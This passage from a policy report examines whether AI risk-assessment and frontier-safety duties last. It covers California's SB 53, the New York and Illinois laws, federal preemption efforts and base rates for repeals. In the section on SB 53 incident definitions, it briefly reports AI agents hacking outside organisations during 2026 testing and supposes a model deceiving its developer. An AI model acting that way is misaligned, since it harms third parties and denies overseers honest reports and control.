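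Neither memorandum requires agencies to publish the assessments. An agency's yearly list can show that it assessed a system without including the findings, so the public can't distinguish a careful study from a form filled in to meet the April 2026 deadline. Unlike NEPA's impact statements, these assessments give opponents little to use in court, which makes them easier for agencies to keep doing and less likely to grow.

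### Scope, votes, the calendar and legal form

A forecaster could have predicted each of these problems. DCWP published its final definition three months before enforcement began, and a forecaster could have inferred from it that many employers would consider themselves exempt. The Algorithmic Accountability Act's sponsor lists showed that it lacked Republican support. Canada had to hold an election by October 2025, so a disputed bill still in committee at the end of 2024 had little time left to pass, whatever Trudeau did. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, so the order was about as likely to survive as the Democrats were to win that November.

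Forecasters can use these warning signs without an analogy to an older law, but each sign mattered in only some of the cases. The number of sponsors doesn't help predict what happens to a rule that a ministry can issue by itself, and an election matters less to a duty set by statute. The forecaster has to find out which obstacle a duty faces next, such as a vote or deadline for a bill, or a dispute over whom the law covers and whether anyone checks compliance for a law already in force.

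The choice of legal form involves a trade-off between durability and reach. Canada's Treasury Board and the American budget office could require assessments without waiting for a legislature, and their requirements have outlasted a failed bill and a revoked executive order, but they bind only government bodies. Biden's order also imposed duties on private developers, using a 1950 law on defence production. Those duties ended when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

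## State safety laws for the most capable AI models

Within eighteen months of Trump revoking Biden's executive order on AI, California, New York and Illinois had enacted safety duties for developers of the most powerful models, using the order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. In the same period, Colorado repealed its requirement to assess AI for discrimination, and other states rejected similar bills. A forecaster who put all American AI laws in one reference class would have been wrong about either the safety laws or the discrimination laws.

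### From veto to law in California

California's legislature passed the first bill of this kind, SB 1047, in August 2024. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the text as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Before training a model using more than $100 million of computing, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill would have banned release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable, and required yearly independent audits from 2026.

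*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly that the bill regulated models by size and ignored how people used them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would burden even the most basic uses of large ones. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence.

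Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Like the vetoed bill, it covers only the largest models, so Newsom's main stated objection was a poor guide to what he would accept. The bills differed more in what they required of developers. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a "light-touch approach" based on the advice of an expert group that Newsom convened after the veto.

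Under the enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue has four main duties:

1. It publishes a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does about that risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.
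2. When it releases a new model, it publishes summaries of its risk assessments and their results.
3. About every three months, it sends the state's emergency office a confidential summary of any assessments of the risks from models it uses internally.
4. It reports any "critical safety incident" within 15 days.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue. A company violates the law if it breaks its own framework, but the law doesn't limit how much risk the company may accept in that framework.

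Legislators weakened SB 53 during its last two months in the legislature. In July, the committee had proposed yearly audits from 2030 and a revenue threshold of $100 million. The final text requires no audits and sets the threshold at $500 million. Legislators also narrowed the definition of an incident, so that losing control of a model counts only if it results in injury or death. Under the July version, property damage was enough.

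That change matters because AI agents being tested in 2026 hacked outside organisations. A developer would probably not have to report a break-in that hurt nobody, unless it caused damage on a catastrophic scale or the model had also deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. New York and Illinois copied this definition.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions. Legislators removed a yearly audit, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and special protection for whistleblowers. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first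 violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Much of the replacement text came from California's law.

The amended law is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and help fund that office. The office can also write rules, including further reporting requirements, without another vote by the legislature, much as California's privacy agency used its powers to require risk assessments.

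Illinois went further by requiring a yearly independent audit, which the law firm Cooley (2026) identifies as the main difference from the California and New York laws. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) reports that the state's House passed the bill, SB 315, unanimously in May 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied, examines its internal controls and describes any material departures from the law. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Unlike some employers in New York City, a developer may not pay for an audit and then withhold the results.

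The audit confirms only that companies comply with their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. A developer with a lax framework could pass, while a more ambitious competitor could fail for missing one of its own targets.

The table compares four texts, including the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text is an official version from before Pritzker signed it. All four use the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

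| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million in computing | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| What they assess or publish | Safety protocol, and tests before release | Framework, and risk summaries for each new model | Same as California, plus registration | Same as California, plus registration |
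| Release at unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban | No ban |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, for violations that cause or threaten serious harm | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
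| Start | January 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for the framework and audits |

Cooley says the whole Illinois law starts in January 2028. The split start dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and fit the bill's text better, because the bill requires developers to register from 2027.

### California's law on auditors

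California took up audits again in 2026 with SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September. The law requires an existing agency to decide by January 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations", but expressly leaves developers free not to hire one. It doesn't create the new state commission to oversee AI described in the opening summary of GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a bill tracker's page. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, evidence that the system went through an approved kind of audit is relevant but doesn't settle the case, which gives companies a mild reason to pay for an audit.

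Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Neither law requires assessments, so neither adds a duty for developers, but they could make a later requirement more practical. The committee that proposed audits for SB 53 had delayed them until 2030 because there were too few qualified auditors.

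### Whether the duty has tightened

No state has tightened its duty on developers since enacting it. California's has not changed since 2025. New York replaced the text that Governor Hochul first signed with a weaker version before the original took effect. That is literally a rollback, although Hochul and the legislators had agreed on the changes before she signed the original. Illinois has only just enacted its law.

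The label "tightened" is reasonable only if the three states' laws are treated as successive versions of one rule. Developers had no state duty of this kind in 2024 and a light one in 2026, and they will face yearly audits from 2028. Even the Illinois law is weaker than SB 1047, which would have banned some releases and required audits two years earlier.

Audit requirements had failed three times before Illinois adopted them: Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included them, California's legislature left them out of SB 53, and New York deleted them from its bill. A forecaster counting these cases in April 2026, weeks before the Illinois vote, would have found no successes in three attempts. But New York dropped its audits partly to match California, so the record was closer to two independent failures than three.

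### Federal attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Despite that vote, supporters of the ban kept pursuing it by other means.

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the challenges have to succeed in court. New York Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the RAISE Act later that month.

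The White House also asked Congress to override state AI laws. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Democratic support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Congress made little progress on AI bills of any kind. None of the eleven that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

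All three state laws let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it also requires equivalent audits. Congress could still override all three laws, and SB 53, by its own terms, would then no longer apply.

### The federal bills of December 2026

By December the leading proposals in Congress had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of them would override stronger state laws.

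- **The FRONTIER Act**, as revised by Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not joined the new version.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Democratic Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations for testing.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

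None of the three is law, and like the Algorithmic Accountability Act, they could lapse when this Congress's term ends or be vetoed. Trump's position is unclear. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him in September as still opposed to regulation. Yet Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise his administration's current approach, and that a White House task force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, a year before the Illinois audits begin. A later president could drop such demands as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's reporting rule.

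### Why these laws did better than the discrimination laws

Colorado's original law covered employers, lenders, landlords and many others, whereas the new state laws put their main duties on a few developers. That left fewer companies to object, but it doesn't fully explain the outcome, because SB 1047 also covered only a few developers and still failed. The developers' existing practices probably mattered more. According to SB 53's legislative findings, the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly required them to continue and to be consistent. Many employers covered by Colorado's law would have had to build a risk programme from scratch.

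The largest developers also changed sides. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News. Trade groups still criticised the bill. Some of the developers' support resulted from the lighter text, so it isn't a fully separate explanation. But they supported the Illinois bill even though its audits made it stricter than California's law. One likely reason is that they could follow a single set of procedures in all three states. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate these states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

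Public alarm over the incidents of 2026 came too late to explain most of the state laws. California enacted SB 53 in 2025, New York finished its amendments in March 2026, and the Illinois House voted in May, all before the laboratories' disclosures that summer. California's SB 813 had its final vote on 30 August, after the disclosures. Its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, linked the signing to warnings about AI from that week in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by his office. But legislators had been working on the bill since 2025, and it places no duty on developers.

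The alarm had a clearer effect in Congress. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill in September. Within three months, other members had proposed licensing and government evaluators, and the main bills no longer overrode stronger state laws. *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (Newsweek, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. So far the incidents have changed what members of Congress propose, but a forecaster should not count those proposals as laws.

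The record best supports starting with light requirements. Newsom vetoed SB 1047. New York cut back the RAISE Act and Colorado repealed its law before either took effect. SB 53 required much less, and two other states then adopted most of its text and added to it. If this pattern holds, a federal licensing bill would probably be cut back before it took effect. The pattern rests on few cases, though, and a fair test would also include any bills with light requirements that failed in other states. The cases also predate the summer of 2026, and another serious incident could make legislators accept strict requirements from the start.

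There is very little enforcement to observe. California's law, SB 53, has applied for only eleven months, and New York's and Illinois's do not apply yet. All three states exempt incident reports from public records laws, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell whether developers are complying with SB 53 or weakening it in practice. From January 2027, California's emergency office must produce a yearly summary of reported incidents, with the companies' names removed.

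## What the cases have in common and where they differ

California's safety law for the largest AI models took effect on time, and two states copied it. Colorado's earlier law on high-risk AI covered far more companies and never took effect. The table compares both with the other duties, old and new, counting time from enactment. A dash means the duty is less than five years old or ended before reaching five years.

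| Duty | Enacted, and legal form | Time to start | Who can go to court over it | Who has the burden | Who is covered | After five years | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEPA impact statement | 1970, statute | None | People harmed by the agency's decision | Agency | All federal agencies | Tightened | Hollowed out |
| TSCA, existing chemicals | 1976, statute | 3 months | Companies and campaigners | Regulator | Makers of 62,000 chemicals | Held, little used | Tightened in 2016, contested since |
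| REACH registration | 2006, EU regulation | 4 years for the largest volumes | Companies, against agency decisions | Company | Anyone making or importing a tonne a year | Held | Held |
| GDPR impact assessment | 2016, EU regulation | 2 years | People whose data rights are infringed | Organisation | Organisations with high-risk uses | Held | Held, changes pending |
| Canada's algorithm assessment | 2019, cabinet directive | 1 year | No right in the directive | Department | Federal departments | Tightened | Tightened |
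| California privacy risk assessment | 2020, ballot measure and agency rules | 5 years | Regulators | Business | Larger businesses | Not yet started | Held |
| New York City bias audit | 2021, city law | 19 months | The city | Employer | Employers using covered tools | Hollowed out | Hollowed out |
| US reports on large models | 2023, executive order | 3 months | Federal government | Developer | A few developers | – | Rolled back |
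| US agencies' AI assessments | 2024, budget office memorandum | 8 months | No right in the memorandum | Agency | Federal agencies | – | Held, after a delay |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2024, EU regulation | 2 years planned, now 3½ | Regulators | Provider | Providers and many users | – | Stalled |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2024, EU regulation | 14 months | Regulators | Developer | Dozens of companies | – | Held |
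| Colorado's AI Act | 2024, statute | 20 months planned, never started | Attorney general | Company | Developers and users | – | Rolled back |
| California's SB 53 | 2025, statute | 3 months | Attorney general | Developer | A few developers | – | Held |
| New York and Illinois safety laws | 2025 and 2026, statutes | 6 to 18 months | State authorities | Developer | The same few developers | – | Not yet in force |

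Every AI duty in the table makes the organisation that builds or uses a system assess it. Only TSCA left most of that work to the regulator. The burden of proof therefore can't explain why some AI duties lasted and others didn't. A private right to sue can't explain it either, because none of the AI duties expressly lets the people it protects go to court over a missing assessment. The AI duties differ more in how many organisations they cover, how much those organisations had to change, and how long they had before the duties took effect.

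### What each old law would have predicted

The three most often cited precedents each suggest a simple forecast. NEPA suggests that courts will expand a procedural duty in its first few years. TSCA before its reform suggests that the duty will lie dormant, and the GDPR suggests that it will start on the planned date and that other governments will copy it.

| AI duty | NEPA: courts expand it | TSCA: it lies dormant | GDPR: it starts on time |
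|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Wrong, officials expanded it | Can't tell, because nobody knows how many assessments are missing | Right |
| New York City audits | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Too early to say | Too early to say | Wrong |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Too early to say | Wrong so far | Right |
| Colorado's AI Act | Wrong | Wrong, legislators repealed it | Wrong |
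| California's SB 53 | Too early to say | Too early to say | Right |

The NEPA forecast was wrong in all three cases that are settled. The GDPR forecast, that a law would start on time, was right in three of six. The TSCA forecast was right in one of three, and even that success is doubtful because TSCA and New York's law lay dormant for different reasons. Under TSCA the regulator had to prove its case, whereas employers in New York can decide for themselves that the law doesn't apply to them.

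The second half of the GDPR forecast, that other governments copy the law, has a mixed record too. New York and Illinois copied SB 53, but most bills resembling Colorado's law failed. South Korea's law has a category much like the EU's high-risk systems, but it is too early to say how far the AI Act will spread.

Retreat from regulation may also spread. Goodwin lists the EU's delay and the federal campaign against state laws among the signs of worry about overregulation that led Colorado to reconsider. The timing only partly supports this, because EU negotiators agreed on the delay in May 2026, when Colorado's replacement bill was already before the Senate. But the Commission had proposed the delay six months earlier, so Colorado's legislators could have known that the EU was moving toward one.

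A forecaster who asked why NEPA's requirements grew would have done better than one who assumed the AI duties would grow the same way. Judges expanded NEPA's duty because opponents could read the impact statements and sue over gaps in them. None of the six AI duties gives outsiders both powers, so the first forecaster would predict no expansion by the courts, and so far there has been none. However, it is easier to pick the right condition in hindsight.

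### What might explain the differences

Fourteen cases are too few to separate the effects of six possible causes. If each cause is either present or absent, there are 64 combinations, and most of them occur in no case. Counterexamples can still rule out the simplest claims.

The political scientist Eric Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* that lasting reforms destroy the political arrangements that supported the old policy. *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, by Patashnik and Zelizer, compares two American examples. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it also arranged to abolish the board that had protected them from competition, and the reform lasted. The tax reform of 1986 closed loopholes but left the rules for passing tax bills unchanged, and lobbyists won new loopholes. Colorado's AI Act was closer to the tax reform, since its opponents could return to the same legislature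 every year. California's voters had limited their legislature's power to weaken the privacy law, and the law's assessment duty survived a five-year wait.

**Private lawsuits** expanded NEPA, but manufacturers' lawsuits cut back TSCA in 1991 and 2026, and xAI's suit added to the pressure on Colorado. Leaving private suits out of a law doesn't necessarily reassure its opponents. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that Colorado's 2024 law gave individuals no right to sue, yet many people feared that claimants would exploit its ambiguities. For now, lawsuits are more likely to shrink AI duties than to expand them, because companies can challenge the laws in court, while people who want more thorough assessments mostly can't sue to get them.

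**A long gap before a programme or rule starts** gives opponents time to organise and leaves supporters with no results to point to. Patashnik and Zelizer note that Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, was running within a year of its passage. The Social Security Act of 1935 delayed the first regular pensions until 1942, although workers began paying in 1937. This worried its supporters enough that Congress brought the first payments forward to 1940. Colorado and the EU's high-risk duties fit this pattern, but REACH, the GDPR and California's privacy rules survived gaps of two to five years.

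A better warning sign of delay may be a start date that depends on someone else's unfinished work. The EU's high-risk duties depended on unfinished technical standards, and New York City's audits depended on rules the agency hadn't finished. The GDPR's duties could start without such standards or rules. But this doesn't explain the delay in Colorado, where legislators postponed the law because they couldn't agree on a replacement.

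A compliance profession can defend a law whose benefits are spread too thinly for the public to organise around. Patashnik and Zelizer write that such laws often last because they bring money to service providers, who then protect them. Patashnik adds in a Niskanen Center interview, *Can Democrats design social programs that survive?*, that laws are more durable once companies have made investments that are hard to reverse. German chemical companies' support for REACH fits this well, but NEPA does not, because Congress cut the law back even after half a century of paid work on impact statements.

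Professionals may also comply with a duty in form but not in substance. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that American employers responded to discrimination law with offices, policies and training that often changed little, and that judges came to accept these as evidence of compliance. Selbst, the legal scholar who proposed algorithmic impact statements in 2017, expects something similar from AI companies. The first aim of an impact assessment is to make developers think about harm early. He expects that companies driven by profit and fear of liability will often defeat this aim, because only the companies have the expertise to do the assessments. The second aim, producing records others can learn from, can succeed even if compliance is partial.

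REACH supports Selbst on the second aim, since even the minority of dossiers that were adequate gave Europe far more data than TSCA produced. New York City fits his argument less well, because many employers there produced no audit and some paid for one but kept it private, so the public learned little. Partial compliance is useful only if someone collects the results, as California's emergency office does under SB 53.

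Selbst also warns that "reformers may get only one bite at the apple", in which case a weak assessment law could prevent a stronger one. Congress did take 40 years to fix TSCA. But California passed SB 53 a year after the veto of SB 1047, so a failed attempt doesn't always rule out a later law.

**Concentrated costs** should make a law fragile, because a few big losers organise more easily than many small winners. That fits the asbestos industry's lawsuit but not the American AI laws. SB 53 puts its costs on a few rich developers and has lasted, while Colorado's law spread them widely and failed. The amount of new work each law required fits these two cases better, since SB 53 required much less. Yet REACH and the GDPR required a lot of new work and still took effect.

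**Disasters** help get laws passed. An oil spill preceded NEPA, and the Grok scandal led to the EU's ban on "nudification" systems. There is less evidence that disasters help laws survive. Patashnik and Zelizer observe that opponents can later dismiss a law passed during a crisis as a response to conditions that no longer exist. Their example is the Civilian Conservation Corps, a Depression jobs programme that Congress ended when the Second World War gave young men other work. Disasters also tend to produce rules about the harm in the news, and those rules may not include a general duty to assess risks.

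**Changes of government** explain the clearest reversal in the table, Trump's revocation of Biden's order. Elections most threaten duties like those in the order, which one person can cancel. They explain much less elsewhere. The federal agencies' assessments survived the same change of president. In Colorado, the same governor signed the 2024 law and its repeal, and Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both bills. Rodriguez told CBS News that the first law was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of my time". A close vote doesn't explain the repeal either, because the 2024 law had passed by comfortable margins.

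### Where AI fits no precedent well

All these comparisons assume that AI is enough like chemicals, railways or personal data for the same causes to operate. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) tests a similar assumption for medicines. Several politicians and researchers had proposed licensing advanced AI models the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses drugs. Under this system, which Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, a company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

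They identify conditions that make this work for drugs and compare them with advanced AI:

| Condition | Drugs | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can tell what the product is | A specific molecule | A model that others can modify after release |
| It knows who the companies are | Yes | Mostly, but cheaper training could add many small developers |
| Tests can measure the risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, and large trials | Some harms that nobody has yet imagined |
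| It can see that testing took place | Mostly, since trials are registered | Developers share little, and inconsistently |
| It can detect unapproved development | Usually | Possibly, because large training runs need huge data centres |

Even the drug system falls short of this ideal. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had promised 85 further studies, but five years later they had completed only 26. A forecaster should expect at least as many gaps where the regulator has less experience and sees less of the work.

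Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for licensing AI may not exist yet but could develop. American drug law took most of a century to evolve. The Act of 1906 let officials remove bad medicines from sale but gave them no veto over new ones. Congress required review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, after crises and advances in statistics and pharmacology. Illinois followed California's lighter law but added audits, which looks like an early step on the same path. On the drug timetable, a veto would come decades later, but one of the bills now before Congress would require approval of advanced models almost from the start. Carpenter and Ezell reject the idea of a fixed path, writing that "There is no unidirectionality to regulation."

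The speed at which AI changes makes these problems worse. The EPA can spend three years evaluating a chemical and two more writing a rule, and the chemical will be the same at the end. A developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools within weeks, so an assessment of the model may be out of date before anyone checks it.

General-purpose use is a separate difficulty that affects some AI duties much more than others. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that older systems do one task, such as predicting which borrowers will repay, so an assessor can run the system on past cases with known results and count its errors. A model that writes code, stories and legal documents has no single task to measure, and its performance on a standard test may be weak evidence of how it will behave in a particular use. Lawmakers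 therefore rely on easily measured properties such as computing power, which are poor predictors of many harms.

Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses instead. Colorado passed a law that did this but later repealed it, while the state laws with a computing threshold have survived. Regulating uses is easier to defend technically, but so far it has been harder to sustain politically, at least in the United States.

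Rivalry between countries could matter most for rules on developing advanced models. In *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), the physicist Steven Koonin argues that countries won't accept limits that might leave them militarily weaker than a rival. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and radioactive material, but in Koonin's view training a dangerous model looks like any other heavy computing. Carpenter and Ezell are less pessimistic about detection, since the companies that supply computing power may notice the largest training runs. Koonin accepts that countries can regulate how people use AI within their borders, so his argument barely affects comparisons with the GDPR or Colorado's law.

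American policy in 2026 partly supports Koonin. He reports that President Trump withdrew an ambitious draft order on AI, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership. The version signed in June let developers choose whether to share their models with federal evaluators, and it ruled out reading the order as a basis for compulsory licensing. By December, however, a White House task force had given developers a deadline to hire outside auditors. Rivalry evidently weakens the case for strict rules, but it does not decide the outcome.

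These differences make some analogies useless. The history of drug trials can't be used to predict whether tests of AI models will work, because that depends on methods researchers are still inventing. Past regulation is a better guide to delay, repeal and weak enforcement, since AI laws depend on the same legislatures, courts and understaffed agencies as older laws. For those forecasts, the differences mainly add uncertainty.

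A forecaster can widen a forecast by mixing it with an even spread across the outcomes. Suppose older laws suggest a 50% chance that a duty will still hold after five years and a 12.5% chance for each of the other four outcomes. An even spread gives each outcome 20%. Weighting the older laws at 60% and the even spread at 40% lowers the chance that the duty holds to 38% and raises each of the others to 15.5%.

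The 38% figure may be too high, because governments have revised AI duties unusually quickly. Congress barely changed the core of NEPA for 53 years and took 40 years to overhaul TSCA. By contrast, the EU changed its AI Act after two years, Colorado postponed its law after 15 months, the US budget office replaced its memorandum after 12 months, and New York rewrote its safety law after three months. Canada amended its directive after four years and was the only one of the five to make its duty stricter overall. The other four changes all came in 2025 and 2026, under similar political pressure, so they are weak evidence about which way the next revision will go.

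## How often laws are weakened or repealed

The record of assessment duties covers about a dozen cases, too few to show how often such duties fail. Political scientists have followed much larger samples, including hundreds of statutes and thousands of presidential orders. Few of these laws are assessment duties, and each study defines failure differently, so forecasters need to know what a study counted before using its failure rate.

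### Federal programmes, statutes and ballot measures

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracked every domestic programme that the US government created between 1971 and 2003. Its main result, according to the political scientist Patashnik in a Niskanen Center interview, is that a programme has a 4% to 5% chance of "mutating or dying" in each of its first ten years. That includes programmes that Congress turned into something else, so the rate of outright closure is lower. Most of these programmes also pay people who will defend them, whereas an assessment duty costs the people it binds money.

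Repeals of famous statutes are much rarer. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (Ragusa and Birkhead, 2015) lists 89 major repeals by Congress between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years. Estimating the risk to each law also requires the number of major laws in force. If a hypothetical 500 were in force in a typical year, each would have had about a 0.13% chance of repeal per year. The list leaves out failed attempts, such as the more than fifty votes between 2013 and 2016 to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law.

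Amendments are more common than repeals but harder to interpret. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan 2008) studied which significant federal laws Congress later amended. It counted changes that strengthened a law along with those that weakened it, so a high amendment rate would not show that laws weaken over time. It found that laws passed by strong, unified coalitions went longer without being amended than laws passed by mixed coalitions. Colorado's AI Act is an exception, since Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office when the state enacted it and when the state repealed it.

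The longest record covers state ballot measures. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (zdgroff, 2023), a post by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, compares measures that narrowly passed with measures that narrowly failed, using more than 800 close votes since 1900. Chance probably decided many of these votes, so the two groups should be alike in other respects. After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the losing policies became law later, so a bill's defeat is not necessarily final.

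Freitas-Groff counts a policy as surviving if some version of it is in force, which is a looser test than the one in the study of federal programmes. Measures that directly affected many people, or that newspapers covered heavily before the vote, were less likely to survive. AI laws attract a lot of attention, so the 80% figure is probably too high for them.

### Presidential orders

Most executive orders last, even though a president can revoke one with a signature. *The Political Determinants of Executive Order Longevity* (Thrower 2017) examined revocations between 1937 and 2013. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky 2024) repeated that work and extended it to January 2021, covering nearly 6,500 orders. Presidents never revoked 74% of the non-ceremonial orders. An order had about an 11% chance of ending during the next presidential term, and that chance was about 4.5 percentage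 points higher if the next president came from the other party.

An older count gives a lower reversal rate and shows hardly any effect of party. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama’s executive orders* (2017) reports that later presidents reversed 508 of the 4,244 orders issued from Truman to Obama, or 12%. Presidents reversed 7.8 orders a year after a change of party and 7.1 after a handover within the same party. The total is lower partly because this count leaves out presidents' revocations of their own orders, which make up 29% of the revocations in Lowande and Poznansky's data. The count also includes ceremonial and routine orders that nobody had a reason to reverse.

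These rates would have badly misled anyone forecasting the fate of Biden's 2023 order on AI. Adding the full effect of a change of party to the 11% rate gives about 15%, yet Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. He overturned 78 of Biden's orders that day, according to a *New York Times* count cited in a student review at Bowdoin College. In Good Authority's data, the highest total for an entire presidency was 64, under George W. Bush. The long-run average was a poor guide to both a disputed order and a president who used the power far more than his predecessors.

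Presidents also revoke orders less often when the results are hard to undo, as with selling public land or releasing secret documents. They revoked 21% of these orders, against 30% of the rest. Lowande and Poznansky argue that this is because revoking such an order achieves little once it has been carried out. An order to assess AI systems, by contrast, is easy to reverse, because it has an effect only as long as somebody keeps demanding assessments.

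Party control also affects laws and orders differently, so a forecaster who applied the pattern for one to the other would get the direction wrong. Maltzman and Shipan found that a unified coalition makes a statute more durable, but Lowande and Poznansky found that orders issued while one party held both the presidency and Congress were about 3 percentage points more likely to end in the next term. One plausible reason is that a strong majority can write protections into a statute, while a president cannot use an order to bind the next president.

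### Cuts and growth in European law

*Does the European Union have a reverse gear?* (Gravey and Jordan, 2016), the best European study, covers 19 EU environmental laws that the Commission or member states had openly targeted for cuts by listing them for simplification or reform. It follows these laws through 47 legislative reforms, most of them between 1992 and 2014, and records whether each part of a law grew, shrank or stayed the same in each reform. Sixteen of the 19 laws lost something, but cuts were the least frequent of the three results. They were most common in the number of policy instruments, and even there they made up only 12% of the results.

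The laws often lost some instruments while gaining others. The 2006 version of the Bathing Water Directive dropped 26 instruments, such as limits on water acidity, and added ten. Between 1984 and 2006, the rules on shipping waste lost four instruments and gained 30. The Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, Europe's counterpart to NEPA, was cut on two of Gravey and Jordan's six measures. Counting any cut as a failure would put the failure rate at 84%, but the rate for individual parts of laws was far lower.

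Gravey and Jordan chose laws that were under attack and had been reformed at least once, so their sample should exaggerate how often the EU cuts its environmental laws. The sample also ends before the simplification packages of 2025 and 2026. Their later chapter, *New policy dynamics in more uncertain times?*, describes a sharp fall in new environmental proposals and more criticism of existing rules.

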